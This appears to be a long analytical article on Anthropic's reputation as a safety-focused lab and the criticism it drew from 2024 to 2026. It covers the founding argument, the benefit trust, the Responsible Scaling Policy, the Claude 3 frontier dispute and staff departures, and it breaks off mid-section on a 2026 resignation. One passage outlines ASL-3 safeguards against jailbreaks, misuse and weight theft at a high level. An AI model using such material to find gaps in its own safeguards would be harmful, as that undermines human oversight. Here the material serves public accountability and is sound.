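# Anthropic's reputation as the trusted safety lab and the criticism it drew, 2024–2025

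## What Anthropic promised and why safety researchers trusted it

Anthropic is an American company that develops large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that runs chatbots, and sells them under the name Claude. Seven former colleagues from OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded the company in early 2021. They said it would build powerful AI to learn how to make it safe. Many AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems from causing large-scale harm, believed them, and in 2024 several of OpenAI's leading safety staff moved to Anthropic.

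In 2024 and 2025 critics, many of them early supporters, accused Anthropic of dropping or bending its promises. They objected that it had pushed the AI race forward after letting people believe it would not. They also objected to secret clauses that barred departing staff from criticizing it, its lobbying on a California safety bill, changes to its own safety rules and its search for money from Gulf states. Anthropic is now far bigger than when it made the early promises. It joined the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of around $2 trillion, as Moran reported in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

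### The split from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei, the president, had been its vice president of safety and policy. The Council on Foreign Relations credited Dario Amodei with helping to develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that came before ChatGPT. At least nine other OpenAI employees had joined the siblings by June 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021).

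When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed the team's earlier research, which explains much of the founders' standing among safety researchers. The list included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned loose worries about AI into practical research questions, and work on learning from human preferences, a method in which people compare a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. It also included GPT-3 and the scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers increase computation, data and model size. The same people had written well-known safety papers and done a great deal to show that making models bigger works.

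Anthropic's founders explained their departure from OpenAI as a matter of focus. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a podcast by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on threats to human survival, Dario Amodei described a bet that the group had been trying to make inside OpenAI, which he summed up as "scaling plus safety". They concluded that an organisation devoted entirely to that bet would serve it better. Fortune (2023) introduced an interview with him by writing that he quit because he wanted to build a more trusted model. In a press report that Matuschak quotes in *Anthropic AI*, a page of his public notes, two people familiar with the split said that it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

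These accounts are broadly compatible, since a billion dollars from a software company would pull any laboratory towards products. But they rest only on two unnamed people and the founders' own recollections, and this evidence does not establish the popular story that OpenAI did something unsafe and the founders left over it.

### The founding argument

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core views on AI safety*, an essay of 8 March 2023. It claimed that AI systems grow more capable as developers use more computation to train them, and it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Anthropic wrote that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It argued that research on this problem had to rest on experiments, because people who rely on theory alone may focus on problems that never arise and miss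 large ones that do. It also argued that the experiments needed frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at the time.

The argument depends mostly on that last step, for which Anthropic gave several reasons. The worst dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to yield convincing proof.

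Dario Amodei had given an example on the Future of Life Institute podcast. A model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as the model grows. Yet he said that a model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets the sum right 70 or 80 per cent of the time. Someone who had studied only the smaller model would have had no warning of this ability. Anthropic also thought that renting another company's model would not be enough, because studying a model's internals and retraining it require full access.

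By this reasoning, a careful developer has to build the technology that people are worried about. Anthropic acknowledged the danger, writing that work done for safety's sake must not end up hastening the release of dangerous systems, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers with systems far behind the frontier. It called the choice a balancing act and said that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release Claude only when the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. This is the company's own account, but the restraint it describes put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the public's attention.

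Anthropic did not give a rule for deciding when one side of the balance outweighs the other. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, Matuschak found it "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk for a related reason. He wrote that the founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to go faster, and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification, which he could not find. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. The essay mentions competitive races and corporate governance only in passing, so his criticism of it has merit even if the company had more to say elsewhere.

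Anthropic described a range of possible worlds in a passage that mattered especially to people who thought aligning AI, or making it act as its developers intend, might be nearly impossible. In the optimistic worlds, existing techniques are already largely enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, and Anthropic expected to contribute most there. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system much more capable than humans, so nobody should build one. Anthropic wrote that in a pessimistic world its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm, and that in a nearly pessimistic world it might work to halt AI progress temporarily.

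Anthropic added that signs of a pessimistic world might be sudden and hard to spot, and that such a world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. It wrote that, until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, it ought to "always act under the assumption" that the world might be pessimistic or nearly so. This was unusual for a company to write about its own product. It was also open-ended, because Anthropic did not specify what evidence would be sufficient or what acting under the assumption would require day to day.

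### The company's legal form and its trust

Anthropic addressed the problem of incentives largely through its legal structure. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects, alongside stockholders' profits. The purpose in its certificate of incorporation is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

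Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public interest but are not answerable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created what it described as a different kind of stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic promised that this number would grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years.

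Anthropic's board picked the first trustees after a year's search. They included Jason Matheny, who headed the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. After that the trustees were to elect their own successors.

Anthropic meant the trust to intervene only in extreme cases, not in everyday commercial decisions. For example, the trust could make sure that Anthropic tests a future model for catastrophic risks when the leadership might prefer to be first to market. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

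By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's shares carried the right to elect a majority of the board, as the company had promised. According to the prospectus, the seven founders had 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

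### The Responsible Scaling Policy and the race to the top

In *Core views*, Anthropic had also said it would soon make commitments that outsiders could read and check, under which it would develop models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of those commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that a model might acquire, and lists the safeguards that Anthropic must have in place for each threshold before it trains the model further or releases it. A numbered scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL-2, ASL-3, ASL-4), named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, matches the safeguards to the thresholds.

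The clearest example concerns weapons. If a model could give real help to someone trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, ASL-3 safeguards apply. In October 2024 Anthropic published a plan for them. One set guards against misuse by customers:

- limits on who gets access, with vetting for partners who need looser settings
- automatic filters that check requests and answers as they pass
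- slower monitoring of conversations afterwards
- a procedure for spotting and patching jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's restrictions

The other set guarded against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief could run the model without any filters. It included a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights, and decoy copies that would expose an intruder. Anthropic labelled these descriptions non-binding, so the particular measures could change, but its policy still required it to meet the ASL-3 standard.

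Anthropic wanted the RSP to be an example for other companies' risk policies. This is part of a wider idea it calls the race to the top, which is that competitors will copy the safety practices of a successful, careful company because customers and staff expect it or because the practices have proved workable. In its account of the trust, Anthropic wrote that the idea depends on the company being technically and commercially viable.

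That condition matters in the later disputes because, once commercial success counts as a means to safety, Anthropic can defend almost any competitive move as part of its mission, and outsiders will struggle to say which moves go too far. On the day of the stock listing, Dario Amodei described the aim more loosely, as Moran reported, saying it was to improve the industry "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing at any given time".

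### How people showed their trust before 2024

Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded work on threats to human survival, led the first funding round of $124 million in 2021. Anthropic also listed Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as investors in the round. Moskovitz was a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many of them had come to see AI as one of the gravest dangers.

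Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, according to Anthropic. He was chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the movement's most prominent donors at the time. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. FTX collapsed later in 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, so his judgement does little to recommend the company. Investment is also mixed evidence of trust, because investors hope for a return.

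Career advice is better evidence of trust, since the people who gave it had less to gain. 80,000 Hours, a charity with roots in effective altruism that advises people on how to do good through their work, recommended jobs at Anthropic to engineers who wanted to reduce the risks of AI. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute interviewed the Amodeis for about two hours, including a segment on careers at the company, and linked to its job openings. Such advice relied on Anthropic's founding argument that if safety research needs frontier models, talented people who care about safety should work where those models are built and where managers share their concern. It also relied on personal connections. One of Anthropic's first trustees, Zach Robinson, was interim head of Effective Ventures US, an umbrella body for effective altruist projects, so some of the people who vouched for Anthropic moved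 in the same circles as some of those who would oversee it.

### Written, spoken and implied promises

These people relied on different kinds of promises. The public benefit purpose and the voting rights of the trust's shares are in legal documents. The RSP is also in writing, and is precise enough for outsiders to compare one version with the next. In its review of the first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, which anyone could recognise as a lapse because the policy set a three-month interval. But Anthropic wrote the RSP and can change it. It had published eight versions by May 2026, and the dispute over them is about which commitments disappeared and how openly the company said so.

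The pledge to act as if alignment might prove very hard is also in writing, but it includes no test of whether Anthropic has kept it, so no fact could settle a dispute between the company and a critic. On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of their safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise has a similar weakness, because the company itself decides how long is necessary.

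Amodei also gave assurances in conversation. Some early investors left talks with him believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier, though the evidence for what he told them is largely their memory.

The other promises were implied. A company that calls itself a safety company, holds back its first model and recruits people who fear a catastrophe leads others to expect certain conduct, even if it never commits to that conduct in writing. With no text to check, the fair questions are what a reasonable listener would have concluded, and whether Anthropic knew that people had drawn that conclusion and let it stand.

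## The release of Claude 3 and the belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024, and some of its supporters almost immediately accused it of going back on an understanding. They had believed that Anthropic would train powerful models for safety research but leave it to others to release the best model to the public. Nobody could produce a written promise, so the argument was about what Dario Amodei had told people in private and how far his public remarks supported their account.

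### What Anthropic claimed for Claude 3

The Claude 3 models, from smallest to largest, were Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In its announcement, carried in AIwire's *Anthropic Introduces Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), Anthropic claimed that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". It said Opus beat its peers on most of the common tests and described the model as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

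Anthropic also gave a new reason for being at the frontier. A year earlier, in *Core views*, it had wanted frontier models for safety research. Now it hypothesized that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. A company that wants influence has more reason to sell a leading model than one that only wants to study such a model. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024), the technical document for the release, presented the models as tools businesses could use to automate tasks and bring in revenue.

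Claude 3's main competitor was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. On MMLU, a test of undergraduate-level knowledge, Anthropic reported 86.8 per cent for Opus against 86.4 for GPT-4, a gap too small to mean much. Opus's result was more striking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a web search. It got about 50 per cent right, and 59 per cent after being shown five worked examples, while people with doctorates in the relevant field score between 65 and 75. The programmer and blogger Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called it "a really big deal" that another company had consistently beaten GPT-4 after more than twelve months, though he noted that Anthropic had reported the scores itself.

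Readers soon noticed that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 with the original GPT-4 of March 2023 on every test except GPQA, although OpenAI had since released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had obtained higher scores from a newer GPT-4 Turbo by optimising the prompts. One reader collected the published results and found that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo outscored Opus on every test with results for both. That comparison is also flawed, since some of the Turbo scores came from those optimised prompts. *Claude 3*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, nevertheless described Anthropic's figures as a narrow win over GPT-4 Turbo, although the 86.4 per cent belonged to the older model.

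Outsiders who tested Opus and GPT-4 Turbo found them about level. On 267 of the New York Times' Connections puzzles, in which players sort words into hidden groups, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and the next model 17.7. Another tester found Opus very slightly ahead on a benchmark he was building. One commenter first wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, but after using it for a day decided that it did so "at least a little", because it was noticeably better at coding and mathematical reasoning. Opus was also more expensive. By Willison's list, it cost one and a half times as much as GPT-4 Turbo for input text and two and a half times as much for output.

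Anthropic had arguably drawn level with OpenAI's current product and gone slightly past it for some uses. One critic argued that Anthropic was in the wrong either way. If Opus did not outperform its rivals, the announcement was misleading, and if it did, Anthropic had misled the people who expected it to hold back. This is too simple, because a small lead could be consistent with a promise not to take a large one. But the announcement is harder to reconcile with a wish to avoid intensifying competition. Even if customers only believed that Claude was better, OpenAI would feel pressure to release its next model sooner, and several people in the forum debate expected it to do so.

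### The evidence for an earlier understanding

Amodei's recorded remarks and Anthropic's own writing are the easiest evidence to check. On the Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, he said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead or trying to build models that are way bigger than other orgs" or stir up excitement about giant models, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In *Core views*, Anthropic wrote that it was reluctant to publish some research because it did not want to speed up AI capabilities progress.

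In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter, when ChatGPT came out. He added that once this had happened, the company "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

These statements express a preference for restraint, but none of them rules out releasing the best model on the market, and the last can be quoted as easily in Anthropic's defence as against it. Readers who took them together could reasonably expect Anthropic to stay a little behind the frontier, but could not reasonably call that a promise.

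The word "commitment" comes from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's first investors. Around the time of the launch he said publicly that Amodei had left him believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz was recalling his own conversation and, with money in the company, had no obvious reason to invent it. But he later took the post down, so it survives in other people's quotations, and no one in the debate established when the conversation took place.

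Gwern Branwen, an independent writer known for his essays on why larger models keep improving, gave a fuller account. He said he had discussed Anthropic's scaling policy with Amodei at some length in late October 2022 and had come away with the same impression everyone else seemed to have. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but it would give the public access only to "second-best models" and would wait for a competitor to move before catching up. This would let it stay relevant without speeding up the race.

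Gwern's account is more useful than Moskovitz's because it gives a date and describes a mechanism. It separates what Anthropic would train from what it would release, a distinction that much of the later argument ignored. He also thought Anthropic had acted consistently with this policy, since the first two versions of Claude were weaker than GPT-4. But he wrote 17 months after the conversation, in the middle of a public argument, and described a policy and an impression, whereas Moskovitz described a commitment. Even the critics who relied on his account conceded later that they did not know whether he had taken it as a promise. He still told the forum that he should have read the RSP more carefully and would probably stop sharing ideas with Anthropic for a while.

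In November 2025, an activist who had talked to people close to Anthropic published a long critique of the company. He wrote that Nishad Singh, one of the investors from FTX, had come away with the same impression as Moskovitz, and that the leadership had given similar assurances to prospective employees and philanthropic investors, some of whom now felt betrayed. The critique included no statement from Singh, and its author generally withheld his sources to protect them. These claims are second-hand and add little weight until Singh or someone else who was present confirms them.

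Reports of what ordinary employees said are even weaker evidence. One forum member remembered people at or close to Anthropic saying, in effect, that it would not advance the state of the art, but had never asked for specifics. Another recalled an employee saying that the company meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but said the employee later denied it. The 2025 critique originally included a line attributed to an employee about staying near the front of the pack but not at the front. The author removed it after it turned out to be someone else's summary of a private conversation.

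### How Anthropic's staff replied

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, gave the most substantial reply in the March 2024 debate. He wrote that when he tried to understand the company's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that it would refuse to advance the state of the art. He remembered the strategy as "more amorphous than that", with Anthropic thinking carefully about when to release models and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. By 2024, he said, the strategy had become more explicit. Anthropic would make commitments in the RSP meant to keep the company from contributing to catastrophic risk, and would then scale and deploy only within those commitments.

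On this view, the RSP had become the constraint that mattered, and it contains no rule about how Anthropic's models compare with competitors'. Anthropic reported that Claude 3 had not crossed the policy's next capability thresholds, so the policy allowed the release.

Hubinger's memory is also first-hand. It is good evidence that a well-informed person could look into Anthropic in its early days and find no pledge. It does not contradict Moskovitz or Gwern, because he was not present when Amodei spoke to them. The same defence came up in a later exchange, in much the same words: Anthropic's people had certainly talked about being careful with releases, but these were "just general thoughts about strategy".

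A critic in the 2024 debate replied that no one could have learned of a change from the RSP. She had assumed that Anthropic meant to stay at or behind the frontier, so she read the policy as a promise to scale responsibly up to that point, and nothing in its text contradicted that reading. If Anthropic had moved from staying back to going ahead wherever its tests allowed, she wrote, it should have described the old position, the new one and its reasons for the change. Her point is fair, because people can believe that both positions apply if a new rule doesn't mention the old understanding.

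Other employees conceded more than Hubinger did, according to a critic who raised Moskovitz's belief with several of them at a social gathering. Some said that not pushing the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been something they were "generally trying to do" a couple of years before. If this account of a casual conversation is accurate, they disputed whether the plan was a commitment but not whether it had existed.

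Some defenders justified the release by its effects. The forum post *Anthropic AI made the right call* favored competition, arguing that a company with a monopoly on the best model can charge what it likes and attract most of the investment, while comparable rivals split the money. Critics doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise funds. A release can also have good effects and still break an understanding, and the post did not address what investors had been led to believe.

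Anthropic as a company said little. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an outside observer who tracks its safety practices still complained that it had not clarified what it had committed to. He acknowledged that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound by what Amodei had said in conversations.

### Why the accounts might differ

During the fight over SB 1047, the California AI safety bill of 2024, one critic wrote a memo for Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's and Gwern's accounts, and later published part of it. The memo listed these explanations:

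- Both men heard a firmer promise than Amodei had made, and the mistake was mostly theirs.
- Amodei expressed himself badly, in a way that was understandable but likely to confuse people.
- He meant what he told them and later changed his mind.
- He chose open-ended words to reassure an important backer without binding the company.
- He lied to both of them.
- He was deceiving or confusing himself about what Anthropic would do.

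Some serious participants in the debate thought the listeners were at fault. One argued that people in this community tend to hear a current intention as a solemn vow, and then get very upset when someone departs from it. Another found the supposed promise so implausible, for a company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment, that anyone who believed it should examine their other beliefs about Anthropic. Wishful thinking may well explain how an intention became a "commitment" as people repeated it. But it explains Gwern's account less well, because he gave specific details about training, releasing and waiting, and his account matches Amodei's public remarks from the same year. Two quite different people also reached similar conclusions from talking to Amodei.

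Much of the record is consistent with Anthropic having changed its mind. In one commenter's reconstruction, Anthropic intended until mid-2022 to stay at the frontier without pushing it much, and gave this up around the release of ChatGPT. Gwern's conversation took place a month before that release. Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 also suggests that the restraint was real at the time. The less capable Claude models of 2023 are weaker evidence of restraint than Gwern thought, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company is choosing to release second-best models or cannot yet build better ones.

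The date of Moskovitz's conversation is missing but important. If Amodei gave him the assurance before September 2023, the RSP could have replaced it, as Hubinger's account implies. If he gave it afterwards, he was still describing a limit that the RSP, its supposed replacement, did not contain, and the defence that Anthropic honestly changed its strategy is much weaker.

Critics who suspected deception pointed to a leaked investor pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". They argued that if Amodei was telling investors he hoped for an unbeatable lead while telling Moskovitz he would avoid a meaningful one, one of those statements had to be false.

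Gwern himself did not accept this. He pointed out that a company can be too far ahead to catch even if it doesn't sell its best model. Two leading labs might hold improvements in reserve to undercut any newcomer, which would discourage everyone else from spending billions to catch up. The slide is also about training the best models, which his version of the policy allowed. The critics replied that "anyone" naturally includes OpenAI, and that investors were unlikely to put up billions for a product designed to be second-best. Their reading is the more natural one for a sales pitch, but the deck does not prove that Amodei lied to anyone.

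Proving that Amodei was deliberately vague would require his exact words to Moskovitz or Gwern, or messages from the time that showed what he intended. Without such evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether he was vague on purpose or just careless. Self-deception is even harder to identify, because someone who has talked himself into a new view will describe it as an honest change of mind.

The memo's writer thought that the choice between most of these explanations mattered less than it seemed. He wanted to know how far to rely on Amodei's next reassurance, and even innocent confusion would be a reason to be cautious about someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology. A participant in the 2025 debate similarly concluded that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour, though he thought it was probably good that the company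 had pushed the frontier.

The better-supported complaint is that Anthropic did not clear up the confusion once it was public. A short statement would have been little trouble, even one telling people not to treat an employee's spoken remarks as binding. Defenders answered that the company could hardly be blamed for keeping quiet when critics had been so hostile on such thin evidence, and that most of its customers simply wanted better models. But people had made decisions based on the belief. Engineers who worried about a race had reason to prefer an employer that was staying out of it, and Gwern had been giving the company ideas. The evidence shows that Anthropic knew about the impression by March 2024 at the latest and left others to argue about it. It does not show that the company set out to create the impression, and the defenders are right that nobody has measured how much the company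 gained from it.

### What Anthropic's releases have done since

The small benchmark gaps in March 2024 between Opus and GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo mattered only while people could still argue that Anthropic was just catching up. By November 2025, its critics could write that new Anthropic models routinely pushed the frontier, and in the autumn of 2026 its latest models were competing with OpenAI's for first place.

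The company's language also changed, and by 2025 the RSP referred to addressing risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability". Anyone who joined or invested in Anthropic by then could read its position in the policy, which was not possible for the people who spoke to Amodei in 2022.

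## Safety researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic

Less than three months after the argument over Claude 3 began, Jan Leike, who had just resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's long-term safety team, announced that he was joining Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, made the same move in August 2024. Both hires helped Anthropic's standing, because people who had worked at OpenAI seemed to be choosing its rival as the better place to make AI safe. Leike's public explanation supports that reading, but Schulman's does not, and Schulman left Anthropic within months.

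### Jan Leike's move

Leike had run OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team studied how people could control future AI systems far more capable than they are. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, Leike followed, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research instead, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024).

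Leike publicly explained why he left OpenAI, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Leader Leike to Join Rival Anthropic* (2024). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, until the disagreement reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should have put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. He also said his team had sometimes struggled in its last months to get the computing power it needed, which he compared to "sailing against the wind", according to the newsletter Data Phoenix.

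On 28 May he announced on X that he had joined Anthropic to "continue the superalignment mission". The same day, OpenAI set up a new safety committee that included its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg covered both events in one short story and noted that Anthropic had billed itself as the more safety-focused company.

Leike's new team took on three lines of research:

- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided, for example by having other AI systems help them.
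- Weak-to-strong generalisation asks whether a capable model can learn to behave well from a weaker supervisor's imperfect guidance, as future systems would have to learn from people.
- Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do part of the work of aligning AI.

Leike was to report to Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and the company's existing researchers on scalable oversight would gradually start reporting to Leike. Anthropic had therefore given him a programme much like the one he had lost at OpenAI, and staff to carry it out. This is good evidence that the company wanted the research done, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave when safety research conflicted with a product launch, which was Leike's central complaint about OpenAI.

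### John Schulman's short stay

Schulman's explanation was much milder. He wrote that he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that at Anthropic he could do so alongside people deeply engaged with the topics that most interested him. He added, "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", and said its leaders had been very committed to investing in the field.

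Leike had said nearly the opposite about OpenAI three months earlier. Perhaps Schulman's projects had the computing power that Leike's lacked, or OpenAI had improved after the public criticism. Schulman may also have been being polite to old colleagues. His short statement does not make clear which explanation is right, but counting him among the researchers who left OpenAI over safety requires ignoring what he wrote.

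John Schulman had left Anthropic too by early February 2025. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, reported that he had stayed five months and cited two unnamed people who said he was joining the new company of Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Schulman did not answer a request for comment, and his reasons remained unclear. His departure is no stronger evidence against Anthropic than his earlier move was against OpenAI.

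Some safety researchers left OpenAI but did not join Anthropic. Steven Adler announced his departure in January 2025. According to *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025), he called the global race towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, a "very risky gamble". He later co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and became one of Anthropic's harshest critics.

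### What outsiders can infer from a move

Leike had worked at OpenAI but knew Anthropic mostly from the outside, so his move is strong evidence about OpenAI but reflects a well-informed guess about Anthropic.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalled how he came to take a junior job at the company between late 2022 and spring 2023. He was leaning towards a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team when an Anthropic co-founder took him aside after lunch to talk about how to make AI go well. Vendrov said the government would do nothing until it was far too late. The co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching closely, and that he spoke to them regularly and they trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was the moment he decided to join. He wrote from memory and gave only the gist of the conversation, but if his account is right, he chose Anthropic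 because a founder impressed him with a claim he could not check.

New staff learn more about the company once they arrive, but still see only part of it. Vendrov warned readers that he had "very little idea" what was happening in the company overall, then or later, and that he was leaving out things his confidentiality agreements covered. A safety researcher can see whether a team gets enough computing power and whether managers listen to bad news, but probably isn't present when the chief executive talks to investors or when the company decides how to lobby on a bill. Much of the criticism of Anthropic concerns those conversations and decisions. Evan Hubinger, for instance, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had never come across the understanding about the frontier that Dustin Moskovitz and Gwern Branwen remembered.

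Secret clauses also barred some departing staff from criticising the company, so their silence was weak evidence that they were satisfied. NDTV's column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reported, citing unnamed former employees, that the house view on existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity) was difficult to contradict in conversation with other staff. People who join a company because they share its central belief will tend to agree about it, but that agreement makes their confidence less independent than it looks. If researchers trust Anthropic partly because their colleagues do, an outsider should not count each one's trust as a separate judgement.

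Pay, friendships and research resources also draw people to a company. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees were millionaires by the time of its stock market listing in November 2026, according to a press digest in The Week. Nobody knew in 2024 how much the shares would be worth, but any recruit could see that they might be worth a lot. Wanting the money need not be selfish, since for an effective altruist, having more to donate is a reason to take the job. A recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would pledge to give away two-thirds of his equity and told him that all the co-founders had made such a pledge. But money explains why people work at a leading laboratory better than it explains why they pick Anthropic over OpenAI, since OpenAI's shares also became enormously valuable.

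Friendship better explains why they chose Anthropic. Its founders had all worked at OpenAI, so OpenAI's staff were joining people they knew or knew of. The founders were also close outside work. Over the years, more than half of them lived in a San Francisco house that the Amodei siblings shared with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), which relied on a Wall Street Journal profile. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei and joined the company in 2025. Schulman cited his prospective colleagues as a reason for moving, and a good researcher might well follow such colleagues to a company without examining its safety rules.

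Leike's need for computing power is a more informative motive because it bears directly on safety. If Anthropic gave alignment researchers resources that OpenAI had withheld, it was better for safety in at least that respect. Whatever his motives, his move also improved the company by giving it an experienced leader for work that few people can do. But a company can fund safety research generously and still release models too early, and researchers who join to do that research are not necessarily endorsing the releases.

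### Who has left Anthropic

Anthropic reported in its prospectus that "regrettable attrition" was 1 per cent over the twelve months to September 2026, and Freedom Bunker reported that the company credited its culture. Employers generally use the term for departures they would have liked to prevent, so the company decides who counts. With more than 5,000 employees, 1 per cent would be about fifty people.

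The number is low, but it does not measure trust in the company's safety. It covers the twelve months before the largest stock offering in history, when anyone holding unvested shares had a strong reason to delay leaving. The figure also does not show where people went, so it cannot establish whether more researchers were still moving from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way.

Two people who did leave Anthropic made their reasons public. Mrinank Sharma, who joined in 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team, wrote in his resignation letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, and that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. This is a serious complaint from the head of a safety team, but a vague one. The letter, which PC Gamer mocked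 for its footnotes and closing poem, also included a good deal of praise for Anthropic and said the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, not only from AI. In the passages the press quoted, Sharma does not identify a decision in which Anthropic put its values aside, so outsiders cannot tell whether he meant a particular failure or the ordinary strain of working at a fast-growing company.

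### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's departure on 8 September 2026 got far more attention. Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not one of the safety researchers whose arrival had helped Anthropic's reputation. He had been at Anthropic for four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gave three years, which was his total at both companies.

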